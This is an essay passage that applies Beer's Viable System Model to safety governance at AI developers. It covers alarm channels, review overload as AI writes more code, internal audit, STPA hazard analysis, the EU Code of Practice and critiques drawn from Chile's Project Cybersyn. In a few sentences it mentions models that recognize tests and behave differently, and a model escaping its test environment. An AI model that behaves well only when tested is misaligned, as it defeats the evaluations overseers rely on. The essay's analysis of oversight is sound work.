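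An emergency would reveal a missing or inadequate algedonic channel. The engineer who first noticed the problem would have to persuade a manager, who would have to persuade another, and each could reasonably ask for more evidence. Staff would give different answers when asked whom to call at night. Directors would learn of the incident from the news. A company would also have this fault if a customer's urgent warning sat in the general support queue.

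A timed record of alarms reaching the board within hours would be evidence against this fault, and so would a successful drill. The record should include some false alarms. If every alarm that reached the board proved correct, somebody lower down was probably confirming each one first, which causes the delay the channel is supposed to avoid.

### How much a channel can carry

A channel can exist and still be too small. The second of Beer's four principles of organization, which he set out in *The Heart of Enterprise* and reprinted in his 1989 account of the model, is that a channel must be able to carry relevant information faster than the sender produces it. For example, if testers produce 40 findings a week and the launch committee can consider 30, the backlog grows by ten a week. After twelve weeks it reaches 120, and a new finding waits four weeks for its turn. Beer asked for a higher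 capacity rather than an equal one because even a committee that could consider exactly 40 would fall behind. A quiet week followed by a busy one would leave a backlog that average weeks never clear.

The third principle concerns transducers, which re-encode information as it crosses a boundary. A transducer must be able to distinguish at least as many states as the channel it serves. Suppose testers rate a model as low, medium or high on each of twelve dangers, which allows 3^12, or 531,441, different results. A form that shows the committee only one overall colour, red, amber or green, reduces these to three. Beer's principles concern only relevant information, and most of the lost distinctions would not affect the committee's decision, but some would. "Amber" might stand for a slight cybersecurity risk that a filter can handle or for a biological risk that calls for a delay, and the committee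 would have to treat the two alike.

Widening the channel after that point does not help, because the committee cannot recover information that the colour omits by discussing it further. A test score can also lose information earlier, for instance if the model recognizes the test and behaves differently.

Beer's fourth principle requires all this to continue over time without gaps or lags. His first, the easiest to overlook, is that the varieties of managers, operations and the outside world "tend to equate" whether or not anyone plans for it, so designers should make this happen with the least harm and cost. For example, an overloaded committee will get through its agenda somehow. If nobody has decided what it can safely skip, its members will decide for themselves, perhaps by approving items they haven't had time to read.

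Pérez Ríos uses these principles to define a fault called incomplete or inadequate channels. A sound channel needs enough capacity, suitable transducers, and a sender and receiver in each direction. At an AI developer, signs of the fault would include a growing backlog, findings that arrive after the launch decision, and reviews that get shorter as releases get more frequent. Testers might also never hear what became of their findings, so they would not learn which details the committee needs. The fault would be less likely if reviews stayed thorough in the busiest month, or if a committee member who asked about an odd score got the underlying logs before the vote.

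### What happened when programmers doubled their output

A company that makes ordinary business software provides good evidence of such an overload. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which is merged when it becomes part of the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

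The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold because more people were submitting them, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month and handled the extra load mostly by approving more of them without comment.

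The number of pull requests with no human review grew even faster than their share. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 by the end, and the number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99, roughly nine times as many. The number with a written comment rose from about 39 to about 65, so people were giving more substantive reviews in total, but the number of pull requests grew much faster.

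This is very close to what we would expect from Beer's first principle. The load and the capacity came back into balance, partly because managers brought in automated review and partly because reviewers said less. The company measured success by merged pull requests, which reflected the gain in speed but not the loss in review, so a chief technology officer who watched only that number would have had no reason to worry.

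It is much less clear whether the loss did any harm. If reviewers had let more bad code through, we would expect developers to have undone more of it later. But He and colleagues found that reverts, which undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that more pull requests dilute the share of reverts, and that neither measure captures slow-building problems or defects nobody has found.

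The study strongly supports the claim that a review channel can become overloaded without its managers' figures showing it. It gives no evidence that the overload caused failures, and some of the old reviews may have been unnecessary. The flat revert rate is less reassuring for AI safety review, because bad business software often crashes or draws customer complaints, while a model's dangerous ability may go unnoticed until somebody uses it.

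AI developers face the same pressure. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each reported that AI writes at least three-quarters of their new code. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot keep up, and the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam has written, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Bodkin and colleagues, who collected these statements, could not measure review inside the companies, so they studied public AI projects from 224 organizations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, human comments per thousand lines of code fell by more than half. Counting only reviews would have missed this change, because humans kept reviewing about 80% of pull requests with no detectable AI use.

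Having AI do more of the reviewing would, in Beer's terms, increase the reviewers' variety. However, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which draws on a survey and interviews with developers, found no support for the idea that AI review removes the difficulty with volume. The study tested only for correlations, and its interviews suggest that developers may take up AI review because they are already overloaded. Some developers used AI only to decide which changes to review first. A person still makes the judgement in that case, but the AI acts as a transducer, and the person may never see the changes it ranks low.

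### Faults in management

The other three faults concern how people in charge relate to one another. They are harder to identify from outside because each can lead to the same event, such as a launch that goes ahead over the testers' objections.

System 5 collapses into System 3 when the people who should set policy get drawn into running operations. At an AI developer, the board would spend its meetings on release dates and chip allocation, and nobody could find a record of the directors deciding in advance how much risk was acceptable. Beer compared such an organization to a cat that has lost its higher brain and can only kick when someone prods it. A developer in this state would tighten its safeguards only after a scandal. OpenAI's rules make this collapse easy because the CEO both funds the safeguards and accepts the remaining risk, but the rules do not show that it has happened.

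Board minutes could be evidence against the fault if they show that the directors settled a dispute over whether to put this year's launch or next year's safeguards first, gave a reason based on the company's purpose, and left the details to managers. Directors who step in during an emergency and then step back do not show the fault either.

Systems 3 and 4 are dissociated when each does its own work but the two hardly interact. According to Pérez Ríos, the planners then think the operations managers are short-sighted, and the operations managers think the planners are unrealistic. At an AI developer, researchers might forecast that next year's model will be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself. People outside the company might admire the forecast, while those who schedule releases don't change their plans. In the other direction, planners might propose safeguards without finding out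 how much computing power the safeguards would need.

Planners and operations are supposed to argue, so arguments between them do not indicate dissociation. Evidence against dissociation would be a forecast that changed a release schedule, or objections from operations that changed a forecast. An observer should look for both, because planners can talk to operations regularly and still have no influence if they always give way.

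In the last of the six faults, System 1 dominates because the operating units are too powerful for management to hold them to its limits. The team behind a developer's most profitable model might start a training run and get approval afterwards, take over chips that managers had promised to safety researchers, or get an exemption whenever a rule caused a delay. The clearest evidence against this fault would be a case where managers turned down a request from the strongest team and the team complied. A team making its own choices within agreed limits is not a sign of this fault, because Beer wanted operating units to have that freedom.

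These faults need different remedies. Suppose a company releases a model despite a bad test result. If the product team released it without permission, System 1 is too strong, and management needs the power to withhold chips or block a release. If the CEO approved it from a summary that left out the bad result, the company should fix the summary. If the directors had taken over the launch, a better summary would only involve them more in running it. The diagnostician has to establish who knew what, and when, before recommending a remedy.

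### How quickly a diagnosis can be made

Beer claimed that a knowledgeable user of the model could expect to find about half a dozen causes of concern "within a day or so" of first contact with an organization. He wrote that this speed gave him more confidence in the model than the ease of the investigation did. He added that practitioners often found problems that staff had deliberately hidden, because such problems "tend to signal themselves".

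An experienced consultant can probably find six faults in a day, and a developer about to release a model would value the speed. But few large companies would have none of the 26 faults in the catalogue. To show that the six are the right ones, two diagnosticians would have to reach the same list separately, or someone would have to make the list before knowing which launches went wrong. Beer's 1989 account reports neither test. He did suggest a standing team of organizational pathologists who would rush to failing organizations to save them or learn why they failed. The team would also need to visit healthy organizations to find out whether they had the same faults.

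Other researchers have tried to make the diagnosis depend less on one person's judgement. *Aligning Organizational Pathologies and Organizational Resilience Indicators* (Morales Allende, Ruiz-Martin and colleagues, 2017) links Pérez Ríos's faults to an existing questionnaire about how well an organization would cope with a crisis. People rate 53 statements, grouped into 13 indicators, on an eight-point scale. Low scores for leadership and decision-making, for example, suggest that System 5 has collapsed into System 3. The researchers call these links hypotheses. The same low scores are also among the signs of a poorly defined identity and of a badly designed structure, so a company with those scores would know that something was wrong at the top but not which fault it had.

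*Identification of organisational pathologies* (Cardoso Castro and Espinosa, 2020) combines the model with social network analysis, which maps who communicates with whom. Such a map is especially useful for finding missing channels. At an AI developer, it could show that the staff who test for biological risks never contact anyone who approves launches, even though the official organisation chart connects them. It would be less useful for finding overloaded channels, because a message that nobody had time to read looks the same on the map as one that changed a decision.

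## Why others prefer internal audit and safety engineering

Internal auditors and safety engineers who have never heard of Stafford Beer look for many of the faults that Pérez Ríos catalogued. An auditor would notice a launch committee's growing backlog, and a safety engineer would ask how an alarm reaches the chief executive. Those who prefer these methods to the VSM argue that the methods lead to much the same diagnoses and offer clearer ways to check them.

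### Internal audit

In corporate governance, internal audit is a team, independent of senior management, that examines how well the company manages its risks and reports its findings to the board. Most listed companies decide where this team fits by using the three lines model from the Institute of Internal Auditors, a global professional association. The first line is the operational staff, who make the product and are responsible for its risks. The second line is specialists in risk oversight, who advise and challenge the first. Internal auditors are the third line and do neither job. They provide independent assurance, which means they tell the board, with evidence, whether the first two lines are managing the risks effectively.

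At an AI developer, the engineers who train a model belong to operations, and the staff who test it for dangerous abilities mostly belong to risk oversight. Internal auditors would check whether the tests measure what the testers think they measure, and whether the results reached whoever approved the launch. Unlike System 3*, which serves the managers in System 3, these auditors report to the board, so they can also examine the managers' decisions, including a CEO's decision to accept a risk.

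Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, made an early case for internal audit teams after finding no public sign that any leading developer had one. Most directors work part-time and depend for information on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, and a cybernetician would call it an inadequate channel. Schuett proposed giving the board a second source of information. The chief risk officer tells the directors how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells them how far they can trust the chief risk officer's methods.

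Schuett also gave reasons why directors might doubt a developer's tests. Testers may never look for some dangerous abilities, and laboratory results may not hold in ordinary use. The people who test a model during training often helped build it, and they have an incentive to play down a bad result. Most tests also show how a model behaves but not why, which is a problem if the model behaves well only because it has recognized the test. Auditors could sit in on discussions of results, interview staff, and compare the company's conduct with its safety framework. They could also hear from whistleblowers who don't trust their managers but don't want to take secrets outside the company.

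Schuett expected internal audit to delay some releases, and warned that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are officially independent. Few people knew both auditing and AI, and nobody had yet worked out a method for auditing a leading AI developer.

In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found little evidence, even at the end of 2025, that anyone was independently checking whether developers followed their own frameworks. They divide audits by what the auditors examine: the model, the systems around it, or the company's governance. An audit of the model might check whether its filters block harmful answers under attack. Model audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but they cost the most and go out of date fastest. An audit of the surrounding systems covers things like access controls,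 logs and incident response.

Governance audits examine who may make decisions and what information they have. These audits are the cheapest, and their findings stay valid longest, but they can miss failures in the controls themselves. Equifax, a credit-reporting company, had written risk registers and incident-handling procedures before its 2017 data breach, yet its staff had not patched vulnerabilities they knew about.

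Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of internal audit who can bring in outside specialists. Employees know the company and can work within its security controls, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An outside firm looks more independent, but it needs broad access to the company's secrets and has a conflict of interest if it also sells the company advice. The head of audit proposes a plan, usually for the next twelve months, and the board approves it.

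The auditors' access determines how much they can conclude. They can judge whether a control is well designed by reading policies and procedures, but they also need interviews and incident records to find out whether it works. Some questions require logs or access to the model itself. Auditors who get enough evidence can offer "reasonable assurance". If the company withholds technical material, they should offer only "limited assurance" and explain how the gap affects their conclusions. The VSM does not require a consultant to grade a diagnosis this way.

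Gomez and colleagues also suggest that auditors ask for documented cases in which the safety framework stopped or substantially changed a decision, and search the board's minutes for launches that went ahead while a safety concern was unresolved. A cybernetician might want the same records but would have to devise these checks independently.

### Accidents as failures of control

Safety engineers have a theory that is much closer to Beer's. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, Nancy Leveson, an aerospace engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a model based on systems theory. She wanted accident investigators to go beyond blame and learn about social and organizational causes as well. STAMP treats an accident as a failure of control, while older theories focused on broken components, human error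 or a poor safety culture, as de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues explain in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026).

In STAMP, each level of an organization controls the level below and depends on its feedback. A regulator sets rules for a company and reads its reports, while the company's managers give instructions to engineers and read their test results. An accident can happen even if every component works as designed, because somebody gave the wrong instruction or gave the right one too late.

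Engineers use a related method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), to look for such failures before they happen. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes its four steps:

1. Define the losses that stakeholders find unacceptable, and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough.
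2. Draw the control structure, showing who gives instructions to whom and what feedback they get.
3. List the unsafe control actions, which are the instructions or decisions that would lead to a hazard in some circumstances.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe control action.

In the third step, the analyst asks what would happen if somebody failed to take a control action, took it when it was dangerous, took it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or kept it in force for too long or not long enough. Going through this list for every control action keeps the analyst from stopping at the most obvious mistake.

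Mylius found that developers' safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but do not describe any structured method of finding hazards in detail. Such a method would let a reader see which decisions the analysts had considered and point out any they had missed, though it would not guarantee a complete list.

### A release based on an old test

Suppose that on March 1 a developer's testers find that a new model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack by itself. Engineers train the model for another three weeks and connect it to new software tools. On March 25 the CEO approves its release based on the March 1 result. A criminal then uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers.

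The loss is the harm to the hospital's patients. The hazard is that the public can use a model whose abilities exceed its safeguards, and it exists from release, whether or not a criminal uses the model. The analyst's diagram of the control structure shows test results going from the testers to the CEO, and approvals going from the CEO to the release team. It shows no channel for the engineers to tell the testers about changes to the model.

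The CEO's approval can be unsafe in each of the four ways:

| Type of unsafe approval | What could happen here | A rule to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The public keeps using a dangerous model while a repaired version waits for approval | The CEO decides on urgent repairs within a day |
| Given when it is dangerous | The CEO approves the March 25 version on evidence about the March 1 version | Each approval names the exact version that the testers examined |
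| Given too early | The CEO approves the release before a retest finishes | The release team waits for the testers' final report |
| In force for too long | Engineers change the model after its release under the old approval | Any substantial change ends the approval |

The last step is to ask why the CEO might approve an untested version. The summary may have given the model's name and score but not its version. The engineers may have reported the changes to testers who had a three-week backlog. In both cases a better channel would help. But the CEO may have known about the changes and thought them too small to matter, or known that they mattered and wanted to release before a competitor did. An STPA analyst has to consider all of these explanations, so the method does not favour a missing channel over a bad decision as the cause.

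An internal auditor could then check whether this had happened before. Gomez and colleagues suggest comparing cryptographic fingerprints of the tested model and the released one. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the code. Suppose the auditor examines the last ten releases and finds that the fingerprints differ in three. The auditor would report the finding to the board, rate its seriousness, recommend a remedy, and name the manager responsible for it and the deadline.

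Anyone with the files can repeat this check, but it can't distinguish a harmless change from a dangerous one, because both alter the fingerprint. If the engineers had only connected the model to new tools, the fingerprint would have stayed the same, so the auditor would also need a record of which tools the testers had allowed the model to use.

### The same case in Beer's terms

Someone diagnosing the company with the VSM would also find the missing link between engineers and testers, and would call it a System 2 fault because nobody coordinated the training and testing schedules. The summary that omitted the version is a poor transducer. System 3* failed because nobody looked directly at the model the company was about to release. If the CEO both wanted the launch and decided how much risk was acceptable, System 5 may have collapsed into System 3.

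All of these descriptions fit, and the VSM does not rank them, so a consultant could recommend a new coordinator, a new form, a new inspector or a more active board. The STPA analyst also finds several possible causes, but traces each one through a specific decision to a specific harm, and each suggests a rule that somebody can later check.

The VSM is more useful for asking whether the company can keep those rules. Suppose a full set of tests takes ten working days and engineers produce a new version every four. The company can then test the exact version it releases only if the engineers stop changing it for ten working days. Otherwise, staff will either break the rule or shorten the tests. An STPA analyst might discover this problem when looking for causes, but Beer's principles require a comparison of the testers' workload with their capacity, and STPA's four steps do not.

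A reviewer looking for Beer's System 4 would also ask who is planning for faster development. If engineers are improving models faster each year, a test result that stays useful for a month now may soon be out of date within a week. A reviewer looking for the algedonic channel, or alarm route, would ask whom an engineer could call on noticing the night before the launch that the versions don't match. A good safety engineer would probably think of both questions, but the VSM makes them harder to forget because every diagnosis has to look for a System 4 and an alarm route.

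STAMP also covers the levels from the regulator down to the machine, so recursion adds less than it might seem to. In this case, Beer's version would also have the diagnostician ask whether the regulator has its own System 3* or relies on a company report that contains the March 1 result.

The VSM does not produce a list of harms to prevent, so a company could repair all its channels without anyone having asked how its AI might harm a hospital, for example. It has no standard for how much evidence a diagnosis needs. It also has nothing like internal auditors' professional standards on independence. Under those standards, staff who move into internal audit may need a cooling-off period before they review controls they helped to design. Beer's rules would let a consultant design a company's channels one year and judge them sound the next.

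The older professions cannot, however, apply their existing methods directly to AI. Auditors have well-tried methods for checking access controls, but Schuett pointed out that methods for AI safety would be hard to write while nobody agreed on best practice. The results of an STPA also depend on who lists the losses. De Troya and colleagues used the method on a Dutch city's software for deciding who qualifies for welfare benefits. Their eight participants came from the city's staff, civil society groups and the offices of municipal ombudsmen, who investigate citizens' complaints. They identified hazards that the city's public register of algorithms did not reveal, including that people might be unable to contest a wrong decision. A developer that asked only its own executives might list lawsuits and stolen trade secrets but omit harm to the hospital.

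Some safety researchers have combined STAMP with the VSM. In *A systemic analysis of patterns of organizational breakdowns in accidents*, Kontogiannis and Malakis (2012) used both to study an accident at a helicopter ambulance service and trace individual failures of control to the organizational patterns behind them. In *Recursive modeling of loss of control in human and organizational processes* (2012), they joined the VSM to a model of how people make decisions and carry them out. Their work suggests that an AI developer could sensibly begin with the harm and the unsafe decision, then use Beer's functions to investigate why the organization kept allowing it. But somebody would have to compare investigations with and without this second stage to show that it is worth the effort.

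### When an audit becomes a ritual

A cybernetician can reply that audits fail too, and that Ashby's law explains why. Auditors may be unable to keep up with what they audit. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, while companies in most industries audit even their high-risk areas only about once a year. A yearly audit of the release process would therefore happen about once every three releases. A rapid review takes six to eight weeks but gives only limited assurance.

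The board may also have too few responses. If the auditors report fifty different problems and the directors only note each one, the directors have only one response. R in Ashby's formula is then 1, and the audit reduces nothing, however good the auditors are. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* similarly argues that control in general can fail because the information is distorted, too coarse or too late, or because the people in charge don't use the power they have.

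Auditors can partly answer this by focusing on what changes slowly. They do not need to examine every model if they can show that the company's process reliably catches dangerous ones. Gomez and colleagues expect governance to be the most stable part, since companies seldom change who may decide what. That looks optimistic for AI developers, given how often Anthropic has revised its policy.

*The Audit Society* (1997), by the British accounting scholar Michael Power, makes the best-known argument that audit can become a ritual. As Schuett summarizes the concern, an organization's legitimacy may depend more on people seeing that it has audits than on what the audits contain. The cyberneticians object instead to a shortage of capacity, which a company could fix with more auditors, faster tests or a more active board. If Power is right, a shallow audit may already give the company the outside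 confidence it wants, so it has little reason to pay for a better one.

Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, takes this further and suggests that regulation can add committees, policies and audits while leaving an organization with less actual control over its AI. One of Frimpong's examples is an advisory committee without a veto, which is also a fair description of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. But the hypothesis is untested, and part of it concerns banks and hospitals that depend on AI from outside vendors. OpenAI and Anthropic own their models and can change them, so any loss of control there would have other causes.

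Power's concern is a reason to judge audits by their effects. Auditors could search for decisions that their past findings stopped or changed, as one would for a safety framework. If five years of reports had never delayed a launch, altered a safeguard or shifted any funding, the audits would probably be a ritual, unless the company's work had been sound all along.

### What the EU code requires

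The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI makes internal assurance close to a legal expectation. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter.

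That chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, requires signatories to make somebody responsible for telling the board, or another suitable independent body, whether the company is handling systemic risks adequately. Signatories don't have to set up an internal audit team, but they can count on meeting the requirement if they follow a model arrangement that closely resembles the three lines. In that arrangement, a board committee oversees the risks, and the executives who run research and products manage them. Another executive, who must not also run research or products, supports and monitors how those executives manage the risks. Somebody such as a head of internal audit provides assurance to the board, with help from an internal audit function "or equivalent" and, where appropriate, from outsiders.

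Signatories must also assess their safety framework at least once a year, and sooner if they have reason to think it no longer works or they are not following it. The assessment must cover any breaches and the reasons for them. This is close to what Schuett wanted from internal auditors, except that the code does not require an independent team.

The code also deals with old test results. Before releasing a model, a signatory must explain to the EU's AI Office why the risks are acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would make that explanation invalid. It must update its report if something seriously undermines the explanation, such as further training, new tools or extra computing power for running the model. If the company deliberately makes such a change to a model already on the market, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed version.

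The developer in the example changed its model before the first release, so it would have had to complete a full risk assessment before releasing it. But a signatory may reuse parts of an earlier assessment that are "still appropriate". The CEO could argue that three more weeks of training had made no real difference and that the March 1 result still held. An internal auditor could challenge that argument before the launch, but only if the board's plan included a review of the release or the auditor had the authority to begin one without waiting for the next plan.

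## Why critics say the model misses purpose and power

Safety engineers start from a list of harms to prevent, whereas Beer started from the organization's survival. Critics, including several systems thinkers, have complained since the early 1970s that his model therefore leaves out what the organization is for and who gets to decide. They could argue over a large case in Chile, where Beer helped the government apply the VSM to much of the country's industry from 1971 to 1973.

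### What Beer and his colleagues built in Chile

Chileans elected Salvador Allende, a socialist, as president in 1970, and his government began to nationalize banks and large companies. In July 1971 Beer received a letter from Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer, asking for advice. According to The MIT Press Reader's *Project Cybersyn*, Flores held the third-highest position in the agency that led the nationalization. Beer flew to Santiago that November. He and Flores planned Project Cybersyn, a network that would carry daily figures from the factories to a control room in the capital.

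Andrew Pickering's *The Cybernetic Brain* (2010), a history of British cybernetics, describes how the network operated. Operations researchers drew a flow chart of each factory together with its managers, typically a workers' committee because the foreign managers had fled. They chose ten or twelve measures for each plant, including one for morale that fell as absenteeism rose. Chile could not afford a computer for every factory, so the plants sent their figures, mostly by telex, to two large computers in Santiago. A program called Cyberstride detected unusual changes in the figures and warned the plant's managers. If the figures were still abnormal after an agreed time, the warning went automatically to the next level up. This was the time-limit version of Beer's algedonic channel.

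The team got much of this running. It set up the telex network in four months and had a temporary version of Cyberstride by March 1972. By November, when the permanent version took over, Beer estimated that the system covered about 400 enterprises and 70% of the industrial economy. The planning tools were less complete. Beer wanted a computer model of the economy to take in new factory data daily and simulate the next ten years, but it never did. He called this "a dream unfulfilled". The operations room reached "experimental working order" in January 1973, with slides and hand-posted notes for displays. The team was preparing to move it into the presidential palace when the armed forces overthrew Allende on September 11, 1973.

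Beer's figures show how many enterprises were connected to Cybersyn, but not how often a warning changed what a manager did. The project is therefore better evidence about who could use its channels, and for what, than about whether they improved Chile's factories.

### Who chooses the goals

Beer described the project in a public lecture in February 1973, and much of the reaction in Britain was hostile. Thomas (2006), in *Is the Viable System Model of organization inimical to the concept of human freedom?*, quotes the early critics at length. One of them, John Adams, called the VSM "a fully elaborated and computerized model of a tyranny". His most useful objection concerned Beer's claim in the lecture that, if a system's objectives were known, one could compute how much liberty it should allow. Chileans were bitterly disputing their country's objectives, so nobody could have done the calculation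 without first taking a side.

Werner Ulrich, a Swiss systems philosopher, developed this point in a 1981 critique of "pure cybernetic reason". The title echoes Immanuel Kant, who distinguished theoretical reason, which explains what is, from practical reason, which helps us decide what ought to be. Ulrich thought the VSM offered only the theoretical kind. It could give an organization "intrinsic control", the ability to stay stable without an outside controller, but not "intrinsic motivation", the ability to choose its own goals and take responsibility for them. A bakery has intrinsic control if it can meet head office's sales target when things go wrong, and intrinsic motivation if its staff can decide to sell fewer loaves and bake better ones.

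Ulrich concluded that Cybersyn's built-in purpose was efficient production. He thought it might help Chilean workers do their jobs well, but only as "better tools of industrial production". In his view, the tool was closer to "managerial fascism" than to the overall aim of democratic socialism.

Thomas replies that freedom has three separate parts: whether anything stops people from doing what they have chosen, how wide their range of choices is, and who sets the limits of that range. Ashby's law applies to the first part. A conference delegate who wants tea in the morning and coffee at lunch can have both only if the kitchen stocks both and she has a way to ask. Productivity affects the range of choices. Allende's coalition estimated that half a million families were homeless and half of all children under fifteen were malnourished, so higher output could greatly widen people's choices.

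This is a good defence of Chile's economic policy, and it makes Ulrich's harshest phrase look unfair. But Ulrich was mainly concerned with the third part. A tester at an AI developer might have a large budget and permission to run any test she likes, and still have no say in whether the company should build the model. On this part, Thomas cites Beer's discussion of how people come to hold beliefs, and argues that the VSM is "value-free" and so not to blame for how a government uses it. He judges Allende's government by a test from the philosopher Karl Popper, who called a state politically free if a majority of citizens can replace their government without bloodshed. Thomas thinks Allende passed. He may be right, but he had to take the test from outside the VSM, which supports Ulrich's argument.

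Beer often told a story about Allende, and he referred readers to his 1983 reply to Ulrich for a discussion of it. In November 1971, Beer was explaining the VSM to Allende. When he drew the box for System 5, he was thinking of the president, but Allende threw himself back in his chair and said, "at last, *el pueblo*" (the people). The story shows that Allende wanted the people to set the country's purpose, but not that Cybersyn gave them any means of doing so.

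Beer did propose a way for the public to respond to politicians. Television viewers would turn a simple dial towards "happy" or "unhappy" while a politician was speaking, and the studio would display the combined result so that viewers could see how the politician reacted to it. He preferred this to opinion polls because pollsters choose the questions, and people's real concerns might lie elsewhere. His son built a prototype with ten dials, but the fifteen friends who tried it quickly learned to rig it together to throw the lecturer off. Chile never introduced the dials.

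Pickering takes the dials as evidence that Ulrich was wrong in principle, because they could have let a society discover its own goals. The government would have learned more about people's moods from the dials, but politicians could have seen that people were unhappy and carried on. An AI developer that surveys the public about its plans can likewise ignore the answers.

### Control from above

The critics also thought Cybersyn strengthened the people at the top. The operational researcher Patrick Rivett asked, "Who controls the controller?" Peter Checkland, another systems thinker, noticed that Beer's supposedly autonomous units had only the freedom "compatible with systemic cohesion", and feared that the centre would decide how much that was.

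Beer was open about this, writing that autonomy has a precise meaning in the VSM and "does not mean zero interference". Pickering also argues that the critics missed the model's most distinctive feature. Beer wanted each level to be able to reject the other's proposals until they found one that both could accept, rather than have orders travel down and figures travel up.

Chile's government showed how easily officials could drop this arrangement. During a truckers' strike in October 1972, it used the telex network to find shortages and work out how to move goods with the transport it still had. The strike failed, and Beer was delighted. Central command makes sense in an emergency, and if a dangerous model escaped from its test environment, nobody would want to wait while several teams negotiated a response. But nothing in the telex network would have made Chile's government resume negotiating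 afterwards. In July 1973 Beer received messages from Allende's political opponents, who wanted to keep Cybersyn once they were in power and drop the "nonsense" about worker participation. Beer found the approach "obnoxious", but they were right that the channels would work just as well for them.

Beer also assumed that senior managers would respond to a factory's alarm by helping, but they might instead close the factories that raised the most alarms. Pickering remarks that a brain does not get rid of an arm because it has pins and needles. This is the most serious form of the complaint that the VSM relies on a biological analogy, because the parts of a body usually live or die together, whereas managers can prosper after dismissing a whole team.

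Anthropic's plan to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs raises the same problem. Researchers will leave their mistakes in the logs if they expect help, but they may try to do their riskier work where it isn't logged if they expect to be fired.

Ulrich also objected to the automatic escalation of alarms. With practice, managers might learn which alarms they could handle themselves, and so protect their staff from a vindictive superior. At an AI developer, however, managers could use the same discretion to bury a warning about a dangerous model. A sensible compromise would be to make escalation automatic for a short list of grave events and leave the rest to managers' judgement.

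Michael Jackson, a British systems scientist, made the broadest criticism of this kind. Espinosa (2025) reports in *Revisiting the Viable System Model as an emancipatory systems approach* that Jackson found the model "unitary" and "functionalist", meaning that it assumed people shared a goal and dealt only with how to organize them to reach it. He also found it unable to deal with individual, social and political issues. But he thought the complaint about Beer's use of variety as a measure was "obviously misplaced". He also distinguished an earlier "management cybernetics", which relied on organic analogies, from the "organizational cybernetics" of the VSM, which Beer had derived from first principles. That derivation answers the charge that the five functions are borrowed from biology, but it gives no reason to think that managers and staff have the same interests.

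Beckford (1993), whose doctoral thesis applied the VSM to a car dealership and other businesses, notes that Jackson and Robert Flood recommended it for situations where people agree on goals or could easily come to agree. Many arguments over AI safety do not fit this description. Two executives who both want a safe launch can use the VSM to improve their reporting. But if one executive wants to launch and the other thinks the company should not build the AI model at all, better reporting will at most show them how much they disagree.

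Espinosa says that Jackson has become more supportive over the decades, and that Beer and his followers have dealt with several of his criticisms, partly by using the VSM in politically charged settings with many stakeholders. Some of the improvement came from adding other methods. For example, Beckford describes practitioners who used Soft Systems Methodology to include the people affected and agree on what the problem was. Combining methods is reasonable, but any success is then partly due to the added method.

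Beckford accepts that autocrats could use the VSM, but only in the short term. An autocrat has to suppress local initiative and pay for heavy policing, while people with different goals work around the rules, as Americans did by drinking in illegal bars during Prohibition. Beckford also argues that an autocracy was never truly viable, because System 5 is supposed to share the identity of System 1. The practical argument is persuasive, and a developer that bullied its researchers would probably lose many of them. The second argument makes autocracy non-viable by definition. The short term can also last decades, since Beckford's examples include the communist bloc, and the Soviet Union lasted almost seventy years.

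When people objected that employees have free will, Beer replied that they could leave an oppressive organization and that their departure "will make no difference to the viable system" unless they were irreplaceable. He had known businesses to fail after losing one man, who in one case had accounted for 85% of sales. A safety researcher who resigns in protest is seldom irreplaceable. The company can usually hire someone else. Her leaving does not make the AI model she objected to any safer, and the people outside the company whom it might harm cannot resign.

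Power also affects what happens to a diagnosis. Beckford observes that senior managers have the most to lose from the changes recommended in a VSM diagnosis, yet they are the ones who must make those changes. If a consultant finds that System 5 has collapsed into System 3, for example, the chief executive may have to give up either launching products or deciding how much risk is acceptable.

### A viable developer can still endanger outsiders

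For AI safety, the most serious objection is that the VSM is designed to keep the organization alive. A developer could have all five functions, fast and accurate channels, and a prompt alarm, and still release a model that does great harm to other people.

Suppose releasing a model now carries a 1% chance of a disaster that would bankrupt the developer, while waiting six months for better safeguards carries a 10% chance that a competitor takes so many customers that the developer fails. The testers report both risks accurately, and the directors understand them. If the directors care only about the company's survival, they will release the model, because the company then has a 99% chance of surviving instead of 90%.

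The answer is the same whether the disaster would kill ten people or ten million, as long as either would bankrupt the company. Nobody in this example has missed a message. A diagnostician could check all 26 of Pérez Ríos's pathologies and find none that explains the decision.

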